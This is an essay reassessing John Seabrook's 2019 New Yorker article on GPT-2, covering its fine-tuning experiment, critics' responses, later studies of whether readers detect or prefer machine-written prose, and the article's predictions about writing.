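# John Seabrook's "The Next Word" after GPT-3 and ChatGPT: reception and hindsight

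## What Seabrook reported and predicted in 2019

John Seabrook's "The Next Word" is a long article about computer programs that write prose. It ran in The New Yorker's October 14, 2019 issue, and online under the title "Can a Machine Learn to Write for The New Yorker?" Seabrook has written for the magazine since 1989 and joined its staff in 1993.

The article centres on an experiment with GPT-2, a text generator built by OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco. OpenAI was withholding the full version, but at Seabrook's suggestion it trained that version further on The New Yorker's archive, and Seabrook tested whether the result could write for the magazine. He also predicted how such programs would affect writing and public life.

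### How a language model writes

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Seabrook introduces the idea through Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that offers to finish a user's sentences. A Google manager told him that when someone types "Have a", the next words are much more likely to be "good weekend" on a Friday than on a Tuesday. A language model can write whole paragraphs in the same way. It picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It doesn't write from a separate outline or check its sentences against the facts.

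The model's estimates depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word in real passages, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters each time to make the correct word slightly more probable. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to these pages and voted them up.

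Fine-tuning is a second round of training on a narrower body of text. It changes the same parameters, so the model keeps its general command of English while its predictions shift towards the new material. In OpenAI's example, the company fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate a review by specifying a star rating and product category.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019 and, citing the risk of misuse, adopted what it came to call a staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. When Seabrook's article appeared, the largest version the public could download was about half the size of the one he had used. OpenAI released the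 full model on November 5, about three weeks after the date of the issue, and The Next Web reported it that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The company opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*).

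### The experiment with the magazine's archive

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, agreed to fine-tune the full GPT-2 on the magazine's archive for Seabrook and promised not to use the archive for anything else. The training material was all the non-fiction the magazine had published since 2007 and some digitised classics going back to the 1960s, but no fiction, poetry or cartoons. A person would have needed almost two weeks of reading day and night to finish it. Jeff Wu, the engineer in charge, said the computation took less than an hour.

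Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, gave the demonstration on a laptop in the company's offices. The screen showed a window for the prompt, the text for the model to continue, and four sliders. Two set the length of the output, a third set how adventurous the word choices would be, and the fourth set the size of the pool of candidate words the program drew from.

Seabrook had brought the openings of some favourite New Yorker pieces. The first was Lillian Ross's 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway, which begins with the novelist's farm outside Havana and its dozens of cats and dogs. He pasted in the paragraph. In the model's continuation, a narrator walks up a path and sees a plump dog gallop by with "a tiny cow of the same name" at its side. There is a puddle of red gravy in front of the house, where Hemingway sits down in a lawn chair.

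Researchers use the term "world-modelling failures" for fluent sentences that describe something impossible or absurd, like those about the cow and the gravy. OpenAI had acknowledged such failures in February, giving the example of fires burning under water. Seabrook did not notice the errors at first. The rhythm was so close to the magazine's that he read the passage as the work of a competent person, who would know that gravy does not collect in yards. He was describing readers' habit of trusting fluent prose as well as a property of the program, and his later worries about deception depend on that habit.

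After a second press of the button, the model gave Hemingway an overcoat "with the body of a ship", three belts of chain-link and an invented remark in Italian about a gouged eye. Seabrook found it odd that a belt, eyeglasses, cigarettes and Italy all appear later in Ross's real profile, which he says was not in the training data. The coincidence is weaker than it looks, partly because cigarettes and Italy are easy guesses for any text about Hemingway. The profile, published in 1950, clearly fell outside the fine-tuning archive, which began in the 1960s, but Seabrook does not say whether anyone had searched for a copy in the eight million web pages used in the first round of training. Amodei told him there was no way of knowing why the model produced particular names and details.

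After three or four presses, the text had wandered far from Ross. The program generated each new passage from the prompt plus everything it had already written, so it built on its own oddities. Seabrook found that shorter bursts kept it on the subject a bit longer, but these too turned into gibberish. He then tried the openings of John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, and after an hour or so his excitement had given way to queasiness.

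OpenAI also let Seabrook log in remotely. On the flight home to New York, he fed the model some of his notes from the visit, and it made up quotations from Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In one, Sutskever muses that sending a single person off to learn French might be better than having a whole computer-science department. Seabrook thought the imitation good enough that he might forget what Sutskever had really said and print a fake line by accident. This was a more practical danger for a reporter than the tiny cow, because a second reading would catch the absurd animal but not a plausible quotation. He concluded that the machine could not help him write the article but could damage it in many ways.

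Each section of the article ended with a button marked "Read Predicted Text", which revealed what the fine-tuned model had produced when prompted with the section's last lines. The magazine disclosed in a methodology note that its staff had kept all settings except length the same, generated more than one response each time, and chosen which to print. The samples therefore show what the model could do when an editor selected from its output. OpenAI had also disclosed that it picked its own showcase samples by hand, that a good sample took a few tries, and that even on subjects common in the training data only about half the attempts were reasonable. The magazine's note does not cover the Hemingway session, where Seabrook describes the output as it came. Within days, the linguist Mark Liberman objected to judging the system by demonstration at all (*GPT-2 sure demos impressively*, 2019).

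### The Pinker Test

Seabrook sent a sample of the output to Steven Pinker, the Harvard psycholinguist, who dismissed it as "superficially plausible gobbledygook". Pinker argued that a program that doesn't retain how it began a sentence will not reliably finish it, and that real language turns meaning into words rather than producing a running monologue that resembles English. Seabrook then put part of this reply into the generator, added the model's continuation, and asked people to identify where Pinker's words ended and the machine's began. He called this the Pinker Test, and the online article invited readers to try it too.

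The machine wrote the last two of the passage's six sentences, and both contain clues that it did. Pinker has just explained speech as a box that takes in a meaning and an intention and puts out words. The fifth sentence is about what is "essentially wrong with this perspective", as if he had been describing a view he rejects. The sixth cites a learning scientist named Phil Zuckerman, who does not exist, though there is a sociologist of that name.

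Almost everyone Seabrook tested picked the wrong place. The two he names, both well informed, were Amodei and Les Perelman of MIT, who with his students had built a program that wrote nonsense essays to expose an automatic essay grader. Only David Ferrucci, who had led the development of Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, found the right place.

The story is close to worthless as evidence. Seabrook does not say how many people took the test. If ten people had guessed blindly among the five breaks between sentences, there would be about a 38 percent chance that at most one of them got it right. In a much larger experiment, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time and marked where a machine took over. Most of the passages were human prompts continued by GPT-2. Across 21,646 guesses, the students found the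 exact sentence 23.4 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Among ten people with that success rate, there would still be about a 28 percent chance of at most one correct answer. We therefore cannot tell from one success in a group of that size whether the readers were fooled or were moderately good at the task.

The result also depends on how guesses are scored. When a passage contained machine text, Dugan and colleagues found that players picked a machine-written sentence 72.3 percent of the time. They often noticed the change, but a little late. Someone who balked at the mention of Phil Zuckerman would also have noticed late, and on a strict reading would have failed the Pinker Test. Players also differed widely in skill, and those who received instruction and a reward for accuracy improved with practice, so the result depends heavily on who is tested.

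Two machine-written sentences are also a very short sample. In an earlier pilot with news stories, reported in *RoFT* (2020), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues found that paid online workers identified the exact point where the machine text began 15.8 percent of the time. The average guess fell about two sentences too late. They concluded that the generators of the day could fool people, but typically for only a sentence or two. Seabrook's test stopped at about the point where readers usually began to notice GPT-2's text. Longer samples and some training helped readers. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), trained raters judged the longest excerpts correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

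### What the article predicted

Some of the predictions came from the people Seabrook interviewed. Amodei explained why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 by saying that a piece of writing used to be "like a certificate that a human was involved", and no longer was. Seabrook himself thought fine-tuning made the full model particularly dangerous, and imagined phony customer reviews, Russian troll farms posting about Brexit on an industrial scale, false analyst reports that set off flash crashes in the stock market, and new tracts in the style of Anwar al-Awlaki, the dead jihadi preacher. He described nearly all of these as things that could happen, and gave no dates.

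Seabrook's sources disagreed about whether such a program could ever think. Sutskever held that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand what it is writing, and that researchers could not rule out reaching understanding once neural networks grew as large as the brain. Ferrucci did not expect these techniques to produce understanding, and was betting on hybrids that would combine machine learning with knowledge coded by hand. Seabrook sided with Ferrucci, writing that GPT-2 could not reason because it lacked "a pre-coded base of procedural knowledge". His explanation for GPT-2's failure can be tested against later systems, because it implies that more data and computing power would not be enough.

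The article closes by imagining a far more powerful descendant of GPT-2, combined with coded procedures, as a "Joycean superauthor" that turns out thrillers, biographies and political analysis so captivating that people stop publishing. "What then?" Seabrook asks, and leaves the last line to GPT-2. This is a thought experiment put as a question, and it would be unfair to mark it right or wrong as a forecast. Six other statements are definite enough to check:

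1. Text no longer certifies that a human being wrote it.
2. Fine-tuned models will produce fake reviews, disinformation, false analyst reports and extremist tracts (Seabrook's own word was "could").
3. Machine text will flood the internet, and models will then train on it.
4. A long, structured narrative is beyond GPT-2, "at least for now".
5. A system of this kind cannot reason without a base of coded knowledge.
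6. Machines will take over more and more everyday writing, such as e-mails, memos, reports and speeches.

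## How the article was received, and what Seabrook wrote next

The article was online by October 8, 2019, six days before the issue date. The linguist Mark Liberman criticised it almost at once on the blog Language Log, and William Benzon quoted the core of his criticism that day in *GPT-2 sure demos impressively*.

### Demonstrations and selection

Liberman mainly objected to the method. He wrote that AI researchers had learned 40 or 50 years earlier not to evaluate a system by demonstration, because people read too much into the behaviour of machines, and anyone who wants to show how good a system is will leave out the failures. He said he would be surprised if Seabrook hadn't done a bit of this with the "Read Predicted Text" samples.

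He was right about the samples, as the magazine's methodology note confirms. The note doesn't give the number of attempts behind each one, and that number matters. If a model wrote well one time in ten, an editor would have a 19 percent chance of getting at least one good sample in two attempts and an 88 percent chance in twenty. The Economist also selected answers for its "interview" with GPT-2 in December 2019. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), it left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed.

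Liberman also used the article to argue against OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. He suspected that malicious text from the program would routinely contain world-modelling failures like the tiny cow, and thought this undermined the company's stated reason for caution. I find this argument weaker, because a propagandist can discard flawed text as easily as a magazine can.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell showed how little effort that takes. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) described giving the version with 774 million parameters the false statement that vaccines cause autism. It continued with a confident passage about brain damage and dead infants, and added links to two real but unrelated scientific papers. She needed a few extra tries to get something that sounded human, and even this text contradicted itself by remarking that vaccines may not cause autism.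 Liberman had correctly predicted this flaw, but Mitchell still found the passage "terrifying".

Liberman recommended thinking about the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "they" means the lions, but if "meaty" replaces "predators", it means the zebras. People get nearly all such questions right, and random guessing gets half. To test GPT-2, researchers replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and check which complete sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

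Mitchell reported that GPT-2 got about 70 percent of nearly 300 questions right, far more than luck would explain. But a group at the Allen Institute for AI found that some of the questions contained giveaways. The words "lions" and "predators" appear near each other more often than "zebras" and "predators" do, so a program can choose correctly without working out which animals ate the others. On a new set of questions without such giveaways, GPT-2 scored 51 percent. The giveaways were a design flaw in the test Liberman had recommended, and he had warned that badly designed experiments are, if anything, worse than anecdotes.

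### What other readers noticed

Most other readers took less interest in OpenAI's decision. Nobody in the MetaFilter thread *The Quality of Mercy Is Not Strnen* (2019) discussed whether OpenAI should have released the model, and the conversation soon turned to whether human beings are just "flesh AI". One participant thought the results were more surprising for what they showed about language than for what they showed about the program, since much simpler statistical models had already reproduced a lot of language's structure. Another found the article "a slog" and complained that Seabrook had hidden how much of AI's history was failure. This reader also made the good point that spotting the nonsense in the Pinker Test depended on knowing something fairly obscure.

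Dan Cohen, who runs a university library, briefly mentioned the magazine's machine-written paragraphs in his newsletter. In *GPT-2 and You*, Cohen (2019) set aside the question of misuse and asked what happens in the reader's mind. He had given the full GPT-2 the opening of *Sense and Sensibility*, and it produced a dull but passable continuation in which the Dashwoods have four children, two of them named John. Cohen argued that readers fill the gaps in any text from their own experience and their expectations of familiar genres. Seabrook's failure to notice the puddle of gravy fits this account well. If Cohen is right, the impression a text makes is poor evidence of what the program understood.

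### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Marcus opened his essay with a remark to Seabrook by Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI that GPT-2, given enough data and computing power, would "do amazing things". Later he attacked Sutskever's bolder statement that a machine with enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus wrote that Sutskever "told The New Yorker" this.

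In fact Seabrook was quoting Sutskever's March 2019 lecture at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. Seabrook had watched it on YouTube, and he asked Sutskever about the statement when they met. Sutskever replied that he had used "understanding" informally, and that "we don't really know what it means" for a system to understand something. He then restated his view that a system ought to understand if it predicts well enough, and will understand incompletely if it predicts less well. Marcus left out this reply, which matters because it makes understanding a matter of degree, so GPT-2's blunders are roughly what Sutskever would have expected from a weak predictor.

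Sutskever's bolder claim was that one cannot predict well enough without understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension. People often understand words they did not predict, as Shakespeare's audience could when he compared the subject of a sonnet to a summer's day. This shows that one can understand without predicting perfectly, but it doesn't address Sutskever's claim.

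Marcus had a better argument. If someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, predicting that the next word will be a number is not the same, he wrote, as inferring what has happened. Sutskever could answer that a good predictor has to give the right number in countless situations it has never seen, which would be very hard without keeping track of events. The disagreement is about how far a program can get with shortcuts, such as using the clues that give away the answers to Winograd questions.

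GPT-2 did poorly on Marcus's tests. Its answer to the sentence about the trophies was a total of five, and its total for four plates with one cookie each was 24. For a speaker who grew up in Mykonos, it gave Creole as the fluent language. Its accuracy was about 20.6 percent on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019. He saw GPT-2 as a huge experiment on an idea he associated with John Locke, that intelligence can come from experience with almost nothing built in. The program had no built-in grammar and no prior knowledge of space, time or objects. He concluded that the experiment had "so far" failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

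Two years later, in *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) put the same prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar example for each, to make sure that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's questions by hand. The newer model answered that there were three trophies and four cookies, and that the speaker from Mykonos spoke Greek. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked.

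Alexander then turned to a critique of the original GPT-3 that Marcus had co-written in 2020. One of its prompts described a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The advanced version had the person take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander gave the advanced version 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original had failed.

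Alexander also argued that the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. In one example, the model wrote that a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish, where Marcus wanted English. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he reworded the prompt to be about a Trenton native's most likely first language, the model completed it with English. His point is fair for a program that continues text, but he rewrote the prompt after seeing it fail, which is another way of selecting successes.

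The reruns show that most of these mistakes did not mark a limit of language models. Two versions of a product can differ in data and training as well as size, so the reruns can't show that size alone fixed the mistakes, which is what Alexander's title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, suggests. Alexander himself said that they don't settle the argument about understanding. He drew a comparison with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords. Programmers could fix one of its silly habits after another, and a critic could still justifiably say that it had nothing like human intelligence.

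### The claim that reasoning needs coded knowledge

Seabrook had argued that GPT-2 could not reason because it lacked coded procedures, which he thought an intelligent machine needs as well as learned patterns. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who had co-founded a company that turned data into written reports, was similarly skeptical of GPT-2's prose, telling Seabrook that "at heart it's still a card trick".

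This was about right as a description of GPT-2, but the explanation was already doubtful in 2019. Mitchell agreed that GPT-2 lacked common sense and thought it had no model of the world. But she also wrote that the attempt to program such knowledge by hand had been doomed, because people know too much, too much of it unconsciously, for anyone to write it all down. She would also have bet against larger networks and more data solving the problem.

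By November 2026, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. One was a conjecture that computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables each take the value 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the output changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its output has constant variance, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), meaning one divided by some polynomial in *d*, no matter how many variables there are.

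The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a low degree if the algorithm reads its input only a few times. An ordinary computer can look up an influential variable, simplify the polynomial and repeat. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that, if their conjecture was true, quantum computers could have at most a polynomial advantage in the number of times they read the input when answering yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

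PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the proof on November 6. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a company whose research system found the proof using a non-public model from Anthropic, which makes Claude. PSI also published a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalled blogging in 2019, the year of Seabrook's article, about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

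A much more famous result followed two weeks later. Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a family of functions central to the study of prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson reported it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a title that ironically uses a dismissive 2021 name for language models.

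These proofs refute the strong form of Seabrook's claim. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow, so fluent nonsense cannot pass. The models also could not have copied the proof of an open conjecture from their training text. They learned their mathematics from data, without programmers first coding a procedure for them to find such proofs.

David Ferrucci's bet on hybrids of machine learning and coded knowledge is harder to settle. A language model combined with Lean looks rather like such a hybrid, since people wrote both Lean's rules and the library of mathematics that proofs in Lean usually build on. Ferrucci deserves some of the credit if a system uses Lean during the search to find out which attempts fail, because the model and Lean then reach the proof together. If Lean only checked a finished argument, the model did the reasoning by itself.

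Sutskever isn't fully vindicated either. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning as well as next-word prediction. A model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. This is still machine learning, so it doesn't support Seabrook's demand for coded procedures, but it goes beyond learning to predict text. Both men were also talking about understanding, and a correct proof is much better evidence of reasoning than of anything else "understanding" may mean.

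### What others used the article for

Most writers who mentioned the article used it as an illustration or quoted from it. ArtsJournal's *A.I. Software Is Learning To Write Prose* (2019) presented it as a story about whether a program could get good enough to write a New Yorker piece. *Predict Pict*, an item in the newsletter NextDraft, repeated Seabrook's worry that if he let Gmail finish his sentences, the machine might soon start thinking for him. Marcus quoted the article and cited its existence as a sign of GPT-2's fame.

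In April 2021 Stephen Marche wrote an essay for The New Yorker about GPT-3 and a writing tool based on it. To show how much larger GPT-3 was, he recalled that Seabrook had taken GPT-2 "for a test drive". Marche also predicted that readers would very soon be unable to assume that a person had written what they were reading. Dario Amodei had made a similar point to Seabrook about writing no longer being a certificate of human involvement, but Marche based his prediction on his own experience with GPT-3.

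A study from Google made less use of the article. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) ran detectors of machine-written text on 500 million web pages and found that a high score also predicted poor writing. They cite Seabrook once, in the first sentence of the introduction, as one of seven references for the attention that text generators had received from researchers and the press. The next sentence, on the dangers of such generators, has no citations.

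Of these writers, only Liberman used the article in an argument about whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, and he used it against the company.

### Seabrook on AI and music

Seabrook returned to AI in 2024 with a New Yorker report on Universal Music's experiments with the technology, which appeared in print as "The Next Scene". He already knew the music business from writing *The Song Machine*, his book about how the industry makes hits. The podcast *Offline* interviewed him that June. A record company is in much the same position as the magazine was in 2019, because it controls an archive that a developer could use to imitate the people who made it. But while The New Yorker opened its archive to OpenAI for a single experiment, a company like Universal, which makes money by licensing its recordings, can sell access.

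## Tests of machine prose, and what has happened to writers' work

The owner of an archive can sell it for imitation only if people want the imitations. Researchers have studied this far more carefully than Seabrook did, first by asking whether readers could recognise machine prose and later by asking whether they liked it.

### Whether readers can tell

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on news articles in 2020. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from newser.com, and the model wrote an article of about 200 words for each. Some 80 Americans then judged whether the articles they read came from a person or a machine. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Articles of about 500 words gave the same result. The readers were making an effort, since a similar group scored 86 percent on articles from a model that the researchers had deliberately made bad. A program selected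 the articles, whereas The New Yorker had picked the best of its samples.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared how well people could spot text from the full GPT-2 and from GPT-3. In the study, 780 paid online workers each judged five short passages, drawn from stories, local news or recipes, as human or machine-written. They were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 percent when it was GPT-3. For stories alone, accuracy fell from 62 to 48 percent. Seabrook's fine-tuned version was probably a little harder to spot than plain GPT-2, since Solaiman and colleagues had reported in 2019 that fine-tuning on narrower material tended to make the program's text seem more human.

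The workers' explanations help to show why they failed. The workers commented on spelling, grammar and style almost twice as often as on meaning, although GPT-3's grammar was good and its mistakes were mostly in content. They also used the same feature, such as a spelling error, as evidence for opposite conclusions. Clark and colleagues gave new workers instructions or a few marked examples, but accuracy rose to 55 percent at best.

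Long experience with language models helps much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words, each paired with a machine-written article on the same subject. Four people who didn't use language models for writing labeled 57 percent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five people who regularly used such models for writing correctly identified 93 percent of the machine articles and rarely mislabeled a human one. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

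The experienced readers knew which words the models overused ("testament" and "crucial", for example) and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

Five people are a small sample, and a majority verdict is more reliable than a single reader's. If each of five readers is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 99 percent of the time. The skill can also go out of date. One of the five had caught at least 87 percent of the articles by earlier models, but caught only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro to make its articles seem more human, this reader caught none, having relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.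 The other four still did well.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants. The participants could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of six language models, including small ones with only 7 billion parameters. The average participant made about two judgments, so the study measures the public's overall ability much better than the range of individual skill.

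### Fine-tuning on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the closest successor to Seabrook's experiment. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, received the same instructions.

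The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's prose. They excluded the contest passages from the training data. OpenAI had trained Seabrook's model, a version of GPT-2, on writing by a magazine's many contributors, and it had only an opening to continue. Each new model imitated a single author and worked from a description of the content, so it didn't have to work out what to write about, the task GPT-2 was worst at.

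The 28 writers also acted as judges, along with 516 college-educated general readers, but no writer judged their own work. The judges saw pairs of unlabelled excerpts, one written by a person and one by a machine, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the original author's style. The table shows how often they picked the machine's excerpt.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
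|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. When judging style, the trained writers chose the machine 74 percent of the time, slightly less than three to one, but the paper gives an odds ratio of 8.16, which can be misread as eight votes to one. The ratio is so high because it divides the odds of choosing the machine (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74), which counts the same preference twice.

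Fine-tuning also removed most of the traces that detection software looks for. Pangram, a commercial detector that had matched Russell's five readers, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés were part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, they explained about a sixth of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much the trained writers disliked it, and afterwards almost none.

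Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred machine-written excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, whereas Seabrook had been able to point to the gravy as a sign of machine writing. Some began to question their own expertise.

In the 2025 experiment, each fine-tuned copy wrote a single excerpt, so thousands of judgments rest on only 30 machine-written texts. The human competitors were also imitating somebody else, which is rarely how writers do their best work. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes graduate students as preferring AI imitations "to the writers themselves", but the judges never chose between a machine and the original author on quality.

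In *a simple question about ai and art*, the writer Ben Mauk asks why nearly all such tests use short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly to isolate voice and style, and partly because they thought the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative unaided. An excerpt can't show whether a story's ending follows from its beginning, or whether the model's next ten stories would be much the same. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a study that found that plot elements recur across a model's stories, while people rarely recreate one another's plots.

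Even so, the evidence supports Dario Amodei's remark to Seabrook that a piece of writing is no longer a certificate of human involvement. Practised readers can often recognise ordinary chatbot prose. Lionel Shriver recounts in The Spectator that readers complained that *Shy Girl*, a horror novel published by Hachette, looked machine-written. Pangram later rated it 78 percent AI-generated, and Hachette dropped the book. Its author blamed an editor's use of AI. But writing can certify human involvement only if AI use can be detected even when someone wants to hide it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author to fine-tune a model and generate a novel's worth of text.

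### What readers prefer when they know

In a preprint of *Bot or not*, a Villanova University study, 1,498 adults read either a human-written story or an AI-generated one. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of which was true. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. *Judgment and Decision Making* published the study in 2026. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that participants could not tell the difference.

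The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), reported that the published study used six stories, three by human authors and three that an AI had generated from them. With only three human originals, the ratings may reflect those particular stories as much as human fiction in general. The effect of the label is more convincing, because readers rated the same text differently depending on who they thought had written it.

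Less formal tests have mostly had similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabelled passages and 54 percent preferred the AI's. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test with eight stories of about 350 words, some of them by award-winning writers. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably identify the machine's stories and liked them better. People chose to take part in both quizzes, so the results may not represent readers generally.

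Translation is an exception. The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports that readers can't reliably identify AI literary translations, yet choose the human version two times out of three. Readers can evidently respond to a difference in quality without knowing its source, so their failure to identify the AI translation doesn't mean it is as good as the human one.

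### Long narrative

Seabrook was right that GPT-2 could not sustain a long, structured narrative, though he added "at least for now". Later models could write much longer texts before losing coherence. *Lost in Stories* (2026) cites 2024 research in which coherence fell as texts grew longer and models struggled at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments). This is roughly 12,000 to 24,000 English words, longer than most magazine articles.

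Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, addressed the problem without retraining the model. Their system keeps a structured record of the characters, what has already happened and what the story still has to deliver, which the model uses as it writes. This gives the model the kind of memory Steven Pinker found lacking in GPT-2. Wan and Chen tested stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words and found no noticeable decline in consistency or writing quality as length increased.

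Benchmark scores don't show whether anyone would want to finish such a book, and the human evaluations are limited. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people judged ten AI-generated books, averaging 49,000 words, by reading five sampled passages from each. Their agreement was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used the same method with two readers per book and called the narrative quality "adequate". Readers of sampled passages can notice that a character's name has changed, but they can't easily judge whether the plot works.

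*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes long fiction as difficult for AI, but it also reports preliminary findings from a study of complete AI-generated novels. The same model produced markedly different fiction depending on the prompts, the workflow and how the researchers accessed it. A disappointing novel from a standard chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what the model could produce with a better setup.

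The limit that Seabrook qualified with "for now" no longer holds for length and consistency. It is less certain whether machines can structure a long story as well as a good author, because few readers have judged whole books under controlled conditions. These tests also concern fiction, while Seabrook was thinking of a New Yorker article, which needs facts and real quotations as well as structure.

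### Everyday writing and professional work

Seabrook predicted that automated writers would do "a little more" of people's everyday writing day by day. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite estimates that by late 2024, language models had helped to write 10 to 24 percent of the text in areas such as consumer complaints, business communications, job listings and United Nations press statements. The estimates don't distinguish text that a model polished from text it wrote entirely. They still support the prediction, though two years after ChatGPT's release the change was more than "a little".

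He was less definite about professionals and thought people would still be needed for literature. Jeremy Gilbert of the Washington Post told Seabrook that no freelancer had lost work to Heliograf, the newspaper's automated reporter, which covered events such as high-school football games. Seabrook could easily imagine that the young reporters who once started on such games would write code instead.

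The evidence since then is mixed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research by Erickson on firms that use AI for creative work, which found that the technology changed people's roles and made their contributions less visible but did not replace them. But the writers in the fine-tuning experiment would earn about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, roughly 300 times the $81 that machine text of the same length costs. The $81 covers only the raw text, and someone still has to plan, select and edit it.

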